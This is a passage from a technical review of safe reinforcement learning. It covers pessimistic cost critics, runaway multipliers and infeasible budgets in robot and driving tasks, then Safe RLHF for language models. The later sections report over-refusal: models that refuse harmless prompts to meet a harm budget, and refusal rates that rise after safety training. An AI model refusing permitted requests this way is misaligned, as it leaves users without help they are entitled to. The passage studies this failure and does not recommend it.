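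It then limits the step length. If the predicted cost is 18 and rises by 2 per unit of step, a budget of 25 limits the step to 3.5, even if the normal maximum is 6. If the predicted cost is already over budget and the direction would raise it further, the step is zero. COX-Q also adjusts the maximum step using recent measured costs. According to the text, steps get longer when there is budget to spare, but the printed formula would do the reverse, presumably because of a sign error.

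These limits depend on the accuracy of the predicted cost, and they use the critics' average instead of a raised bound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't effectively control exploration cost when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

On running tasks, with ten seeds per method, COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below the budget, while each competing method exceeded it on at least one task. In simulated driving, a collision or other serious error incurred a cost of 10, and the budget was 0.01 per episode. Li and colleagues trained each method once and tested it for 2,000 episodes per scenario. For ORAC, they used their own version with the same type of critics as COX-Q.

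| Scenario | Method | Unsafe events in training | Test collisions | Test timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |
| Intersection | CAL | 739 | 23 | 1 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 3,589 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | CAL | 1,675 | 36 | 17 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 3,837 | 28 | 86 |
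| T-junction | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

Over the three scenarios, ORAC had 2.7 times as many unsafe events in training as CAL. COX-Q had 16% more unsafe events in training than CAL but 46% fewer collisions in testing. Part of that reduction in collisions may come from COX-Q's critics, which learn a distribution of costs rather than a single value as CAL's do. ORAC's car ran out of time in 44% of the overtaking tests, so exploring optimistically didn't stop the final policy from being too conservative. Each method had only one training run, so any of these differences could be partly due to chance.

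No method came close to meeting the budget. Even at the intersection, COX-Q's 12 collisions and 2 off-road events amount to an average cost of 0.07, seven times the budget. The agents were over budget throughout training, so Li and colleagues turned off the automatic adjustment of the maximum step, which would otherwise have reduced exploration to zero.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* offers a stronger guarantee by doing the risky part of exploration in a learned model, where its algorithm, SOOPER, tries out optimistic plans. A simulated episode ends wherever SOOPER would hand control to its safe prior policy in reality, so the agent learns to look for better behaviour that doesn't trigger the handover. Each real episode improves the model and tightens the bound.

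With high probability, every episode's policy then has an expected cost within the budget. This guarantee requires a safe starting policy and a model whose error bars contain the true values. The proof also requires heavy pessimism. With γ = 0.99 and a 16-dimensional state, the coefficient on the model's uncertainty is 495 before further factors for the size of the costs, the noise and the confidence level.

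### Averaging the critics instead

ALGD, the method in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), trains six cost critics and averages them, so the agent has no deliberate upper bound to lower. Its diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. This lets the policy favor several quite different good actions at once, whereas the usual normal distribution has a single peak. ALGD also uses CAL's quadratic term, with a coefficient ρ in place of c.

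ALGD met the cost limit on every task and did better overall than CAL, which also had six critics. Training was stable with a single critic, and adding more lowered the cost and its variability. Values of ρ between 0.5 and 2 worked best. At much higher values, the policy concentrated on a narrow set of actions and explored too little.

An agent can meet its constraint in these simulations without an upper bound, but Cheng and colleagues never ran ALGD with one, so the results don't show that averaging is better. ALGD's diffusion policy could explain the difference from CAL, since adding the quadratic term to an ordinary soft actor-critic agent without a diffusion policy brought no consistent improvement. ALGD also took about two and a half times as long to train as CAL.

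Averaging the critics' estimates still does not remove errors they share. In the five-critic example, the average is 18 and the true cost is 19. If the budget were 18.5, averaging would allow an action that exceeds it.

### When does disagreement fail to measure error?

Critics can all make the same wrong prediction, and this is likely when costs are rare. Suppose a driving manoeuvre causes a collision once in 100 attempts on average, and each collision costs 10. The expected cost per attempt is 0.1, ten times the budget in the driving tests. After 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never crashed. In that case, every critic can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero. The predictions then don't differ, so the safety margin is zero for any value of k. A count-based penalty would still be positive, because it depends on the number of attempts rather than on differences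 between predictions.

The experiments fit this explanation. On Safety Gym's navigation tasks, where costs are sparse, Li and colleagues found that the critics underestimated cost early in training and that the agent exceeded its budget in both training and testing. COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference there because it corrects conflicts between reward and cost gradients, which occurred in fewer than 10% of early steps. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost is the main bottleneck in such tasks, ahead of exploration. They suggest replaying the rare costly experiences more often, but did not test this.

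The way the critics learn also affects how much their predictions differ. In CAL, each critic learns from its own prediction of later costs, so differences in those predictions carry back to earlier states. In ALGD, all the critics learn from one shared average, so if that average is 5 too low, all their predictions can end up 5 too low. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method for tasks with rare rewards, trains each critic against the lower of two randomly chosen critics and reports enough variety for good uncertainty estimates. Taking the lower prediction suits rewards, but for costs it would add to the underestimation. Li and colleagues suspect that COX-Q also loses variety, because it pools the predictions of all its critics during training.

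Disagreement can also persist where the average prediction is accurate, for instance because training is unstable. More data may then never remove it. *BCPPO* limits the harm by penalizing disagreement only when it compares actions. It leaves the cost estimate unchanged and sets the multiplier from measured costs, so disagreement can't make the constraint look infeasible. At the default settings, though, the penalty is only about 0.002 times the standard deviation, some 230 times weaker than CAL's at k = 0.5, so it probably contributes little to BCPPO's good results in its own tests.

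## What should training do when no policy satisfies the bound?

A pessimistic bound can exceed the budget because it is too loose, which more data or better tuning can eventually fix, or because no policy can meet the budget. The multiplier rises the same way in both cases, so a designer has to find out which one applies before choosing a remedy.

### Telling true infeasibility from estimated infeasibility

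When no policy satisfies the bound, three numbers are useful for deciding what training should do: the pessimistic bound on the current policy's cost, the average cost measured over fresh episodes of that policy, and the budget d.

| Pessimistic bound | Measured cost | What this suggests | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above d | Above d | True infeasibility, or a policy that is not yet safe | Train on cost alone, then measure again |
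| Above d | At or below d | Estimated infeasibility | Gather data on this policy, or lower the pessimism |
| At or below d | Well below d | Unused budget | Check whether λ is above zero |
| At or below d | Above d | A bound that is too low | Raise the pessimism |

In the five-critic example, the true cost is 19 and the budget is 25. At k = 3 the bound is 26.5, which exceeds the budget even though the true cost does not, and this suggests estimated infeasibility. At k = 2 the bound is 23.7, which is within the budget, but the agent leaves 6 units of budget unused.

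If the bound is above d but the measured cost is below d, this policy fails the bound, but others may still satisfy it. If the multiplier has also kept rising through long training, probably no policy satisfies it. Unused budget isn't a problem if λ is zero, because the agent has no use for the extra cost. If λ is positive and the bound equals d, the unused budget equals the conservatism gap, and the agent is probably losing reward.

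A measured cost above the budget d doesn't prove that no policy is safe, because another policy may have a lower cost. For example, an agent may be stuck at a cost of 26 because it avoids an unfamiliar behaviour that would cost only 20. One policy with a true cost below d is enough to show that the budget is attainable. If an agent trained only to minimise cost still stays above d, that is stronger evidence that the budget is unattainable, but this search can also get stuck.

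Proving infeasibility requires a lower bound on cost. Zuo and Stradi show how to build one when states and actions are few enough to list. S-OPS picks its candidate policies using cost estimates lowered by their margin of error, so with high probability every truly safe policy stays in the candidate set. If that set were empty, the designer could conclude that no safe policy exists. For an ensemble of critics, the rough equivalent is to check whether μ − kσ exceeds d for every policy, but that test has no guarantee.

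### Minimising cost until the constraint is met

One response is to ignore reward whenever the agent is over its cost budget and reduce cost until the agent is back within budget. Constrained Policy Optimization takes a recovery step like this when no policy within its trust region meets the constraint. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that FOCOPS, a successor that needs less computation, has no similarly effective step.

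The outcome depends on which cost triggers recovery. If it is the measured cost and the budget is infeasible, the agent ends up with the lowest cost it can find, which is a sensible fallback where any excess does harm. If it is a pessimistic bound that no policy can bring within the budget, training never goes back to optimizing reward. In the curved example from the discussion of multiplier caps, the agent would settle at a true cost of 15 and a reward of 0, although the budget of 25 allows a reward of 50. A runaway multiplier leads to the same outcome more slowly. Recovery does avoid windup, because training resumes optimizing reward as soon as the bound falls below the budget.

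A gentler version keeps the reward step. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) trains its agents with two updates in turn:

θ ← θ − η₁ ∇ max(0, J_C − d), then θ ← θ + η₂ ∇J_R,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. (The actual reward step uses a standard algorithm, PPO, instead of the plain gradient.) Within the budget, the first update does nothing. If the estimated cost can never reach the budget, both updates continue until they cancel out, which happens when ∇J_R = (η₁/η₂)∇J_C. The agent then behaves as if λ were fixed at η₁/η₂. A ratio of 5 would give a true cost of 17.5 and a reward of 25 in the curved example. The multiplier can't run away, but the two learning rates now set the price of cost, and few designers would choose them with that in mind.

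Recovery can also overshoot. When a small change in the policy changes the cost sharply, an ordinary Lagrangian update may push the cost far below the budget and lose reward for no benefit. *CSPO* therefore scales its correction by the cost's sensitivity to the policy's parameters. With a pessimistic critic, that sensitivity is computed from the same distorted estimate as the cost.

### Relaxing the budget at a stated price

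If the budget is negotiable, the agent can choose how far to exceed it. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let training search for the policy and the constraint together. Written in terms of cost, the problem is

maximise J_R(π) − h(r) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + r.

Here r is the amount by which the agent relaxes the budget, and h(r) is a price that the designer sets in advance. The price rises faster as r grows. At the solution, which Ding and colleagues call a resilient equilibrium,

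h′(r) = λ,

so the agent stops relaxing when one more unit of budget would cost as much as it earns. They prove that such a point exists, and that it is unique if h is strictly convex. Their two algorithms provably converge to it. The proofs need some policy to satisfy some relaxed budget with room to spare, which is much easier to ensure than room under the original budget. The idea comes from supervised learning, where *Resilient Constrained Learning* adapts a model's requirements while training it.

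Suppose every cost in the curved example is inflated by 12. The lowest bound any policy can reach is then 27, which exceeds the budget of 25, so an ordinary multiplier would grow forever. With a penalty of h(r) = r²/2 for relaxing the budget by r, the multiplier equals r and settles at about 4.8. The agent relaxes the budget from 25 to 29.8, but its true cost is only 17.8, and it earns a reward of 26. If the penalty is ten times smaller, the agent relaxes the budget by 19 and its true cost rises to 32, which exceeds the original budget of 25.

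The calculation would be identical if the cost estimates were accurate and the lowest cost of any policy were 27. The agent would again relax the budget by 4.8, but its true cost would be 29.8. Relaxation stops the multiplier from growing without limit in both cases, and only the measured cost shows whether it has merely offset the bound's pessimism or let the agent exceed the real budget.

A linear penalty on the excess r, h(r) = pr for r ≥ 0, has the same effect as capping λ at p. A penalty that curves upwards is less sensitive to a badly chosen setting, because the weight on cost grows with the excess.

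Several recent theoretical results instead relax the budget by a small fixed tolerance ε. Any policy that meets the original budget then has a slack of at least ε, so by the earlier limit on the multiplier, λ* is at most the reward gap divided by ε. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) caps the multiplier in this way, at a value proportional to 1/ε, and guarantees a violation of at most ε. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for worst-case costs over several possible environments, using a fixed weight also proportional to 1/ε. In both papers the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by sixteen.

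The tolerance allows violations to accumulate. In their 2026 work on sample complexity, Liu and colleagues bound the total violation over K episodes by an expression that includes Kε, where ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, that term allows 500 units of excess over 1,000 episodes. A small tolerance also helps only if the original budget is attainable or nearly attainable. In the five-critic example, the bound exceeds the budget by 1.485, so the multiplier would keep growing even with a tolerance of 0.5.

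Control engineers have long used the same device. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019), a controller repeatedly solves a short planning problem. The plan may break its constraints on future states at a heavy penalty, so the problem always has a solution. The paper is clear that this only keeps the planner running. It doesn't make the system safe in a state where danger is unavoidable.

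### FCPO's penalties inside a trust region

Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), the method of Sun and colleagues, combines a straight-line penalty with a limit on how far the policy may move in one update. Methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization look for a better policy that is both close to the current one and within the budget. If the current policy is far over budget, there may be no such policy. FCPO instead maximises

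estimated reward − σ max(0, estimated cost − d)

over the policies close to the current one. Every policy is now a valid candidate, and the penalty ranks those that are over budget. If the budget is attainable and σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, this problem has the same solution as the original one.

Sun and colleagues prove that, if σ is large enough, the excess over the budget never increases, whatever policy training starts from. Once the agent is within the budget, it stays there and its reward never falls. However, the proof requires very small policy updates. The practical version allows larger updates, but its guarantee is weaker and has the same large error term as the guarantee for conservative safety critics.

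FCPO solves its problem by alternating between the policy, a variable for the excess, and a multiplier. Working through the last two updates shows that together they amount to

λ ← λ + ρ (estimated cost − d), kept between 0 and σ,

where ρ is a step size. FCPO therefore contains an ordinary multiplier with a cap at σ. It can't run away, but if no policy meets the constraint, it stays at σ and the choice of σ determines the agent's behaviour.

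Sun and colleagues compared FCPO with four other methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and 10 million training steps. FCPO earned the highest reward on all eight tasks and stayed within the budget on six. It exceeded the budget on two tasks in which a robot has to navigate to goals, with average costs of 29.8 and 31.4, the highest of the five methods. P3O, which uses a similar penalty without the limit on movement, earned almost nothing on those two tasks. Sun and colleagues explain that such a penalty is hard to tune because a large one makes the agent avoid even approaching the budget.

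FCPO's results hardly changed when σ, its cap on the multiplier, varied from 5 to 40. This would be expected if the right multiplier was below 5 on these tasks, since any larger cap then gives the same solution. The choice of σ would matter under an unreachable bound, where σ = 40 would put eight times as much weight on cost as σ = 5. Sun and colleagues tested neither an unreachable budget nor a pessimistic critic.

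### Penalising only the episodes that go over budget

A Lagrangian method charges for every unit of cost, even in episodes that stay well within the budget. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, charge only for episodes that exceed it. They add the cost accumulated so far to the state, so the agent always knows how much budget it has left. Its reward is normal until the accumulated cost passes d. At that step it pays λ times everything accumulated, and afterwards λ times each new cost. The total for an episode with reward R and cost D is therefore

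R if D ≤ d, and R − λD if D > d.

Their example has a budget of 4 and two kinds of route. One has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the other, which is within budget and therefore safe, has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. A Lagrangian agent compares 8 − 5λ with 3 − 3λ and switches to the safe route when λ passes 2.5. The new penalty does not penalize the safe route, so the agent compares 8 − 5λ with 3 and switches when λ passes 1.

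But neither agent finds the best policy for a budget on average cost. Taking each kind of route half the time has an average cost of exactly 4 and earns a reward of 5.5. Every route keeps a probability of at least 0.1, so after switching, both agents earn a reward of 4 at an average cost of 3.4 (the paper prints 3.8). A penalty on individual episodes discourages the occasional high-cost episode that an average budget permits.

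Jiang and colleagues prove that the average cost meets the budget whenever

λ ≥ (R_free − R_strict) / φ.

R_free is the best reward with no constraint, and R_strict is the best reward if no episode may exceed the budget d. The number φ is d minus the largest average cost that any policy can accumulate in episodes within the budget. In the example, the threshold is (8 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 5, although 1.1 was enough in practice. If some policy uses exactly d in every episode, φ is zero and there is no finite threshold. The theorem also assumes that some policy never exceeds the budget. If every episode must exceed it, the penalty applies to every episode, and the objective becomes an ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed λ.

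The method has a clear advantage against estimated infeasibility because it triggers the penalty with costs the agent has actually incurred, so an inflated critic can't make a 19-unit episode count as a 26-unit one. Safe DQN, one of its two algorithms, has no cost critic. Its λ can't run away either, because the algorithm never raises it. When recent episodes have all stayed within the budget, the algorithm lowers λ by 5% at a time, down to a fixed minimum.

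Their other algorithm, Safe SAC, gives up part of this protection. It also filters actions, adding the higher of two critics' predictions to the cost so far and rejecting any action whose total exceeds d. If the critics are too pessimistic, it again rejects every action. In a related ablation, when this happened, the agent took the action with the lowest predicted future cost.

Over five runs on two Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with a budget of 15, Safe SAC earned the highest reward among the methods that met the constraint. In a grid world, penalties of 1, 5 and 10 worked well, while a penalty of 0.001 was about as ineffective as having no penalty.

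### Feasibility labels for an agent that can't collect data

An agent that learns only from recorded data runs no new episodes, so there is no measured cost to check the bound against. One alternative is to use the recordings to decide where to be pessimistic. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FASP, which raises estimated costs only for state-action pairs that seem to lead to danger or that lie outside the data.

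FASP first gives each recorded pair a feasibility score, the largest discounted cost in the next H steps of the same recording:

F(s, a) = max over 0 ≤ t < H of 0.95ᵗ c(s_t, a_t).

If each violation costs 1, the score depends only on how soon the next one occurs. The score is 1 for a violation now, 0.77 for one five steps ahead, and 0.51 for one thirteen steps ahead. Pairs that score above 0.5 get the label "unsafe", so the label means that the next violation is at most 13 steps ahead.

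The labels train a classifier and help to train a generator, a neural network that produces new state-action pairs similar to the recorded ones. The generator takes two inputs besides random noise: the feasibility score and the cost still to come in the recording. FASP uses it to build two sets of artificial samples:

- **Unsafe samples.** The generator runs with ordinary inputs, and FASP keeps the pairs that the classifier marks as unsafe.
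- **Samples outside the data.** The generator runs with inputs slightly beyond the range in the recordings. FASP then passes each result through the network again and keeps those that the network reproduces badly, a sign that they don't resemble the training data.

FASP trains the cost critic in the usual way, with the added requirement that its average prediction over these artificial samples must be at least a threshold ε_cost. A learned multiplier λ_c enforces this. Tao and colleagues show that it adds

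(λ_c / 2) × (share of the pair in the artificial samples) / (share in the recordings)

to the critic's target. Pairs that are common in the recordings and rare among the artificial samples keep nearly their normal target. A matching rule holds down the predicted reward of the artificial samples, in case the policy still finds a dangerous action attractive.

FASP was the only one of eleven methods whose average cost, over 20 episodes and three seeds, stayed within the budget on all nine robot tasks. It earned the highest reward among the safe methods on seven of them. Its average normalised reward was 0.72, compared with 0.48 for FISOR, which is also designed to identify where safety is feasible. In driving tasks, FASP stayed within the budget with only a quarter of the data, while an agent that imitated safe recordings did not.

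FASP used only about 8% of its cost budget on average. On the Car-Circle and Ant-Velocity tasks, other safe methods used more of their budgets and earned more reward, so FASP may have lost reward there by leaving budget unused.

### Do wrong labels recreate the problem?

A feasibility label is useful if it marks the states from which no action can avoid danger, but FASP bases its labels on what happened in the recordings. If a recorded driver crashes into a wall ten steps after a state in which braking would still have prevented the crash, FASP labels that state-action pair unsafe because the driver didn't brake. The paper bases its score on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can stay safe. But the paper's recursive formula for the score uses the worst available next action, whereas a test of whether safety is possible would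 use the best one.

A dangerous state can also be labelled safe because the driver swerves at the last moment or because the crash is 15 steps away.

Training can then spread these errors. The generator's copies of a recorded pair get the same label, and bootstrapping carries raised costs back to earlier states. FASP also uses ε_cost both as the lower bound on the artificial samples' average cost and as the policy's budget. If most of the policy's available actions resemble those samples, their predicted costs will be close to the budget or above it. The labels would then cause another case of estimated infeasibility, and the policy's own Lagrange multiplier would keep rising.

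Tao and colleagues varied the label threshold, though they didn't check their labels against the true safe region. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning and marks more pairs as unsafe. In the table's normalised results, a cost below 1 is within the budget.

| Label threshold | Steps of warning | AntVelocity: reward | Cost | PointGoal2: reward | Cost | CarCircle: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
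| 0.95 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 4.50 | 1.03 | 2.40 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 24 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

(By the paper's formula, the last row should be 45 steps.) At the strictest setting, the AntVelocity agent earned no reward and incurred no cost, just like agents that stop doing their task under an inflated critic. The default of 0.50 was too cautious for CarCircle, where 0.75 earned half again as much reward and still met the budget. But 0.75 exceeded the budget on the other two tasks. The threshold therefore has the same role as the pessimism coefficient k, and no single value suits every task. The threshold is harder to correct, because adjusting κ from measured costs, as CAP does, would require fresh episodes.

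### When no action passes at a single state

Even if a good policy exists overall, an agent can reach a state where every action appears to break the budget. It may have already used too much of the budget, or the critic may be wrong. Kwon and colleagues' shield must handle this possibility at every step. It protects an agent whose network is fixed and which adapts to a new task only through the history it has accumulated in that task.

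The shield lists the possible actions or, if they are continuous, samples eight from the policy. For each one it takes the highest prediction from four cost critics and subtracts it from the remaining budget to get a margin. Kwon and colleagues tested two rules for using the margins. The hard rule rejects every action with a negative margin and, if none is left, takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The soft rule, their default, rejects nothing. It multiplies each action's probability by

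exp(−overspend),

where the overspend is the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, or zero if it doesn't.

Suppose three sampled actions have predicted costs of 12, 13 and 15, and the remaining budget is 10. The soft rule chooses them with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. Cutting the remaining budget to 5 would not change these probabilities, nor would overestimating every action's cost by the same amount, because either change adds equally to every overspend and the common factor cancels. If the predicted costs were almost equal, at 12, 12.1 and 12.2, the soft rule would leave the policy nearly unchanged, with probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%. The hard rule would always take the first action, even if the difference were only noise. The soft rule therefore makes an agent less likely to get stuck when its critics predict nearly the same cost for every action,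 but it may choose an action that actually exceeds the budget.

The published shield also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before comparing it with the critics' predictions. This offsets some of the pessimism from taking the highest prediction.

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on 100 new tasks in each of five environments. In four of them, the shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one, and its cost was equal or lower after the first few episodes. In the fifth, HalfCheetah, where a robot runs with a target speed, the average cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the reward also fell, from 253 to 154. The budgets ranged evenly from 0 to 5, so the shielded agent left most of the average budget of 2.5 unused.

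Kwon and colleagues link this caution to prediction error. The shield's critics work on a compressed description of the state, which the system learns partly by predicting how it will change. On HalfCheetah the prediction error was 0.046, five times the next largest. If the description is poor, the critics have less information and may rate good actions as too costly.

Their other measurements make this explanation less certain. The shield doesn't use the predicted next state to choose actions, so prediction errors can affect it only through the learned description. Kwon and colleagues found that these errors changed the predicted costs less on HalfCheetah than in any other environment, although the critics' scales may differ between environments. Sampling more actions raised both reward and cost on HalfCheetah, so eight samples may have been too few to include a fast action that was also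 safe. The hard rule also earned more reward there than the soft one, but it incurred more cost.

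## Does this happen when language models are trained against a learned harm score?

Developers can train a language model with a reward, a cost, a budget and a multiplier, just as they can train a robot. A chatbot that refuses harmless requests is the counterpart of a robot that stands still. Safety training often makes such refusals more common, but very few experiments test whether a pessimistic cost bound is responsible.

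### From collisions to harmful answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of a language model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. If there is only one score, people have to weigh helpfulness against harm in every comparison.

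Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, scored helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which should give harmful answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score. Training then maximises the language model's average reward while keeping its average cost at or below the limit d. Dai and colleagues set d to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two.

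Their multiplier update is

λ ← λ exp(αλ (J_C − d)),

where α is a step size and J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores. Because λ also appears in the exponent, a large multiplier changes faster than a small one. Suppose the cost stays 1 above the budget, with α = 0.04 and λ = 1 at the start. The ordinary update would raise λ to 2 after 25 updates. This one raises it to about 18, and three updates later λ passes 100,000. Under an unreachable bound, this rule would therefore run away much faster than the ordinary one. It also recovers faster. At λ = 18, a single update with the cost 1 below the budget cuts λ by half, so there is little windup.

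Dai and colleagues saw no runaway multiplier. In the first round, λ fell once the model met the constraint, which kept training from pushing harmlessness further at the expense of helpfulness. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the model more helpful. For comparison, they trained models with seven fixed weights on the harm score. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 made the model less harmful but reduced its helpfulness too much.

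In later work, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that limits its multipliers with a smooth tanh function, and found that they stayed high for too long after the model had met its constraints. The paper then replaced the tanh with simple clipping. The constraints were meant to prevent exploitation of the reward models rather than harm, but the same kind of delay makes an agent over-cautious.

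### Refusing is a cheap way to meet the budget

A language model can usually refuse a request, whereas a robot may have no safe option, even standing still. If refusals have an average harm score below the limit d, a model that refuses everything meets the constraint, so the problem is feasible. Pessimism then makes it infeasible only if the added margin exceeds the gap between d and that average score. Long before the margin gets that large, the model can satisfy the tighter constraint by refusing more often, which makes it less useful while the multiplier looks normal.

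Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two common tests for it, XSTest and OR-Bench, which use harmless prompts that sound risky. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a prompt of this kind.

Refusing keeps a model within the cost budget only if the cost model scores refusals as safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked about getting sensitive information from government databases. The model declined and called social engineering dangerous and unethical, but the Safe RLHF cost model scored this refusal 0.70, which counts as unsafe. If most refusals scored this way, the model might be unable to stay within the budget.

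### A pessimistic constraint and a separate test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make the harm constraint explicitly pessimistic. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final safety test and trains on the rest under the constraint

mean cost + K(δ) × s ≤ d.

Here s is the standard deviation of cost across answers, and δ is the acceptable probability of returning an unsafe model. The coefficient is

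K(δ) = 4 t_B/√B + 2 t_m/√m,

where B is the training batch size, m is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_m are the matching cut-offs from Student's t-distribution at confidence 1 − δ. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra margin is there because training checks the constraint again and again on the same prompts, which can make a model look safer than it is.

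After training, the model answers the m reserved prompts, and the algorithm computes

mean cost + t_m s/√m.

If this upper bound is at or below the budget, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model. Under the test's statistical assumptions, the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the budget is at most δ.

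The training constraint is far stricter than the test. With δ = 0.1, m = 4,000 and a batch of 32, K is about 0.97, while the test adds only 0.02 standard deviations. If s is 5, training requires a mean cost 4.8 below the budget, while the test requires a margin of only 0.1. At δ = 0.01, the training margin would be about 9.

This bound covers a different error from the ensemble bounds used for robots. Training and testing use the same cost model to score answers, so the bound guards against an unlucky sample of prompts but not against a cost model that fails to detect harm. The bound also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

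### What the high-confidence experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tested only δ = 0.1. They ran 30 trials with the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, using 1,000 training prompts in each. Every model passed the safety test, so the algorithm never returned "No Solution Found", and none was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. This is consistent with the promised 10% limit, but a method that failed 9.5% of the time would also have no failures in 30 trials about one time in twenty.

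They also trained Llama3.2-3B once at each of five budgets (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF met all but −9 and −12. Even a much lower budget was therefore attainable, which supports the view that strict infeasibility is rare here.

The table compares HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF. The first column of results uses the trained cost model, and the other two use a GPT-4-family model as judge on 100 prompts.

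| Model | HC-RLHF answers scored safe | More helpful: HC-RLHF / tie / Safe RLHF | Less harmful: HC-RLHF / tie / Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 57 / 14 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 99% | 55 / 15 / 30 | 46 / 25 / 29 |

The pessimistic constraint did not make the models less helpful in this comparison. But HC-RLHF also uses a different training algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, so the gain in helpfulness may have little to do with the constraint. Helpfulness ratings also measure over-refusal only indirectly, because a model can write better answers to most prompts and still refuse some harmless ones.

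### Evidence that isolates pessimism

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with the starting model's, and the designer chooses how much weight to put on the worst answers. Its pessimism therefore concerns tail risk rather than missing data. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and three random seeds each.

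With equal weight on all answers, 92% of answers were safe according to the cost model, and helpfulness was about level with Safe RLHF. With all the weight on the worst answers (CVaR), 97% were safe, but Safe RLHF's answers got the higher reward-model score more often, as expected with a more pessimistic constraint. However, a weighting that rises exponentially towards the worst answers reached 96% with no clear loss of helpfulness. A weighting concentrated around a single point in the distribution gave less helpful answers, and only 88% were safe, though this figure varied widely between seeds. The shape of the weighting seems to matter as much as the degree of pessimism.

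Neither experiment measured how refusals of harmless prompts change with the pessimism coefficient, which would be the direct test. In RLHF, researchers have mostly used ensembles to make the reward estimate pessimistic, as in the methods that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes.

### A cost model can be too high without an added bound

The cost model may overestimate harm even if nobody deliberately raises its scores. Pandit and colleagues trace this to the rankings used in training. When two safe answers are compared, one must still be ranked as more harmful, and training pushes its score up. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels.

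A Safe RLHF model answered 1,000 prompts. Human experts confirmed at least 714 of the answers as safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 as safe. On XSTest, the cost model accepted 18 of the Safe RLHF model's answers to harmless prompts, while humans accepted 221.

These figures conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, who report that their cost models classified 85% to 96% of test answers correctly. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since Pandit and colleagues deliberately included harmless answers with alarming words such as "lock picking".

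A model trained with Safe RLHF still responded properly to 221 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest (88%). An inflated cost model therefore does not necessarily cause widespread refusal, since a roughly uniform overestimate does harm only through the multiplier.

### Refusals after safety training in general

Several studies measure how often models refuse harmless prompts before and after safety training that doesn't use a pessimistic cost bound. *TRACE* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to resist attacks spread over several messages and varies the radius of a training penalty. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model to reject undesirable descriptions of itself. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares its method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safety data.

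| Training | Test | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE*, radius 0.01 | XSTest | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| *TRACE*, radius 0.05 | XSTest | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| *TRACE*, radius 0.1 | XSTest | 5.5% | 22.9% |
| *TRACE*, radius 0.2 | XSTest | 5.5% | 47.5% |
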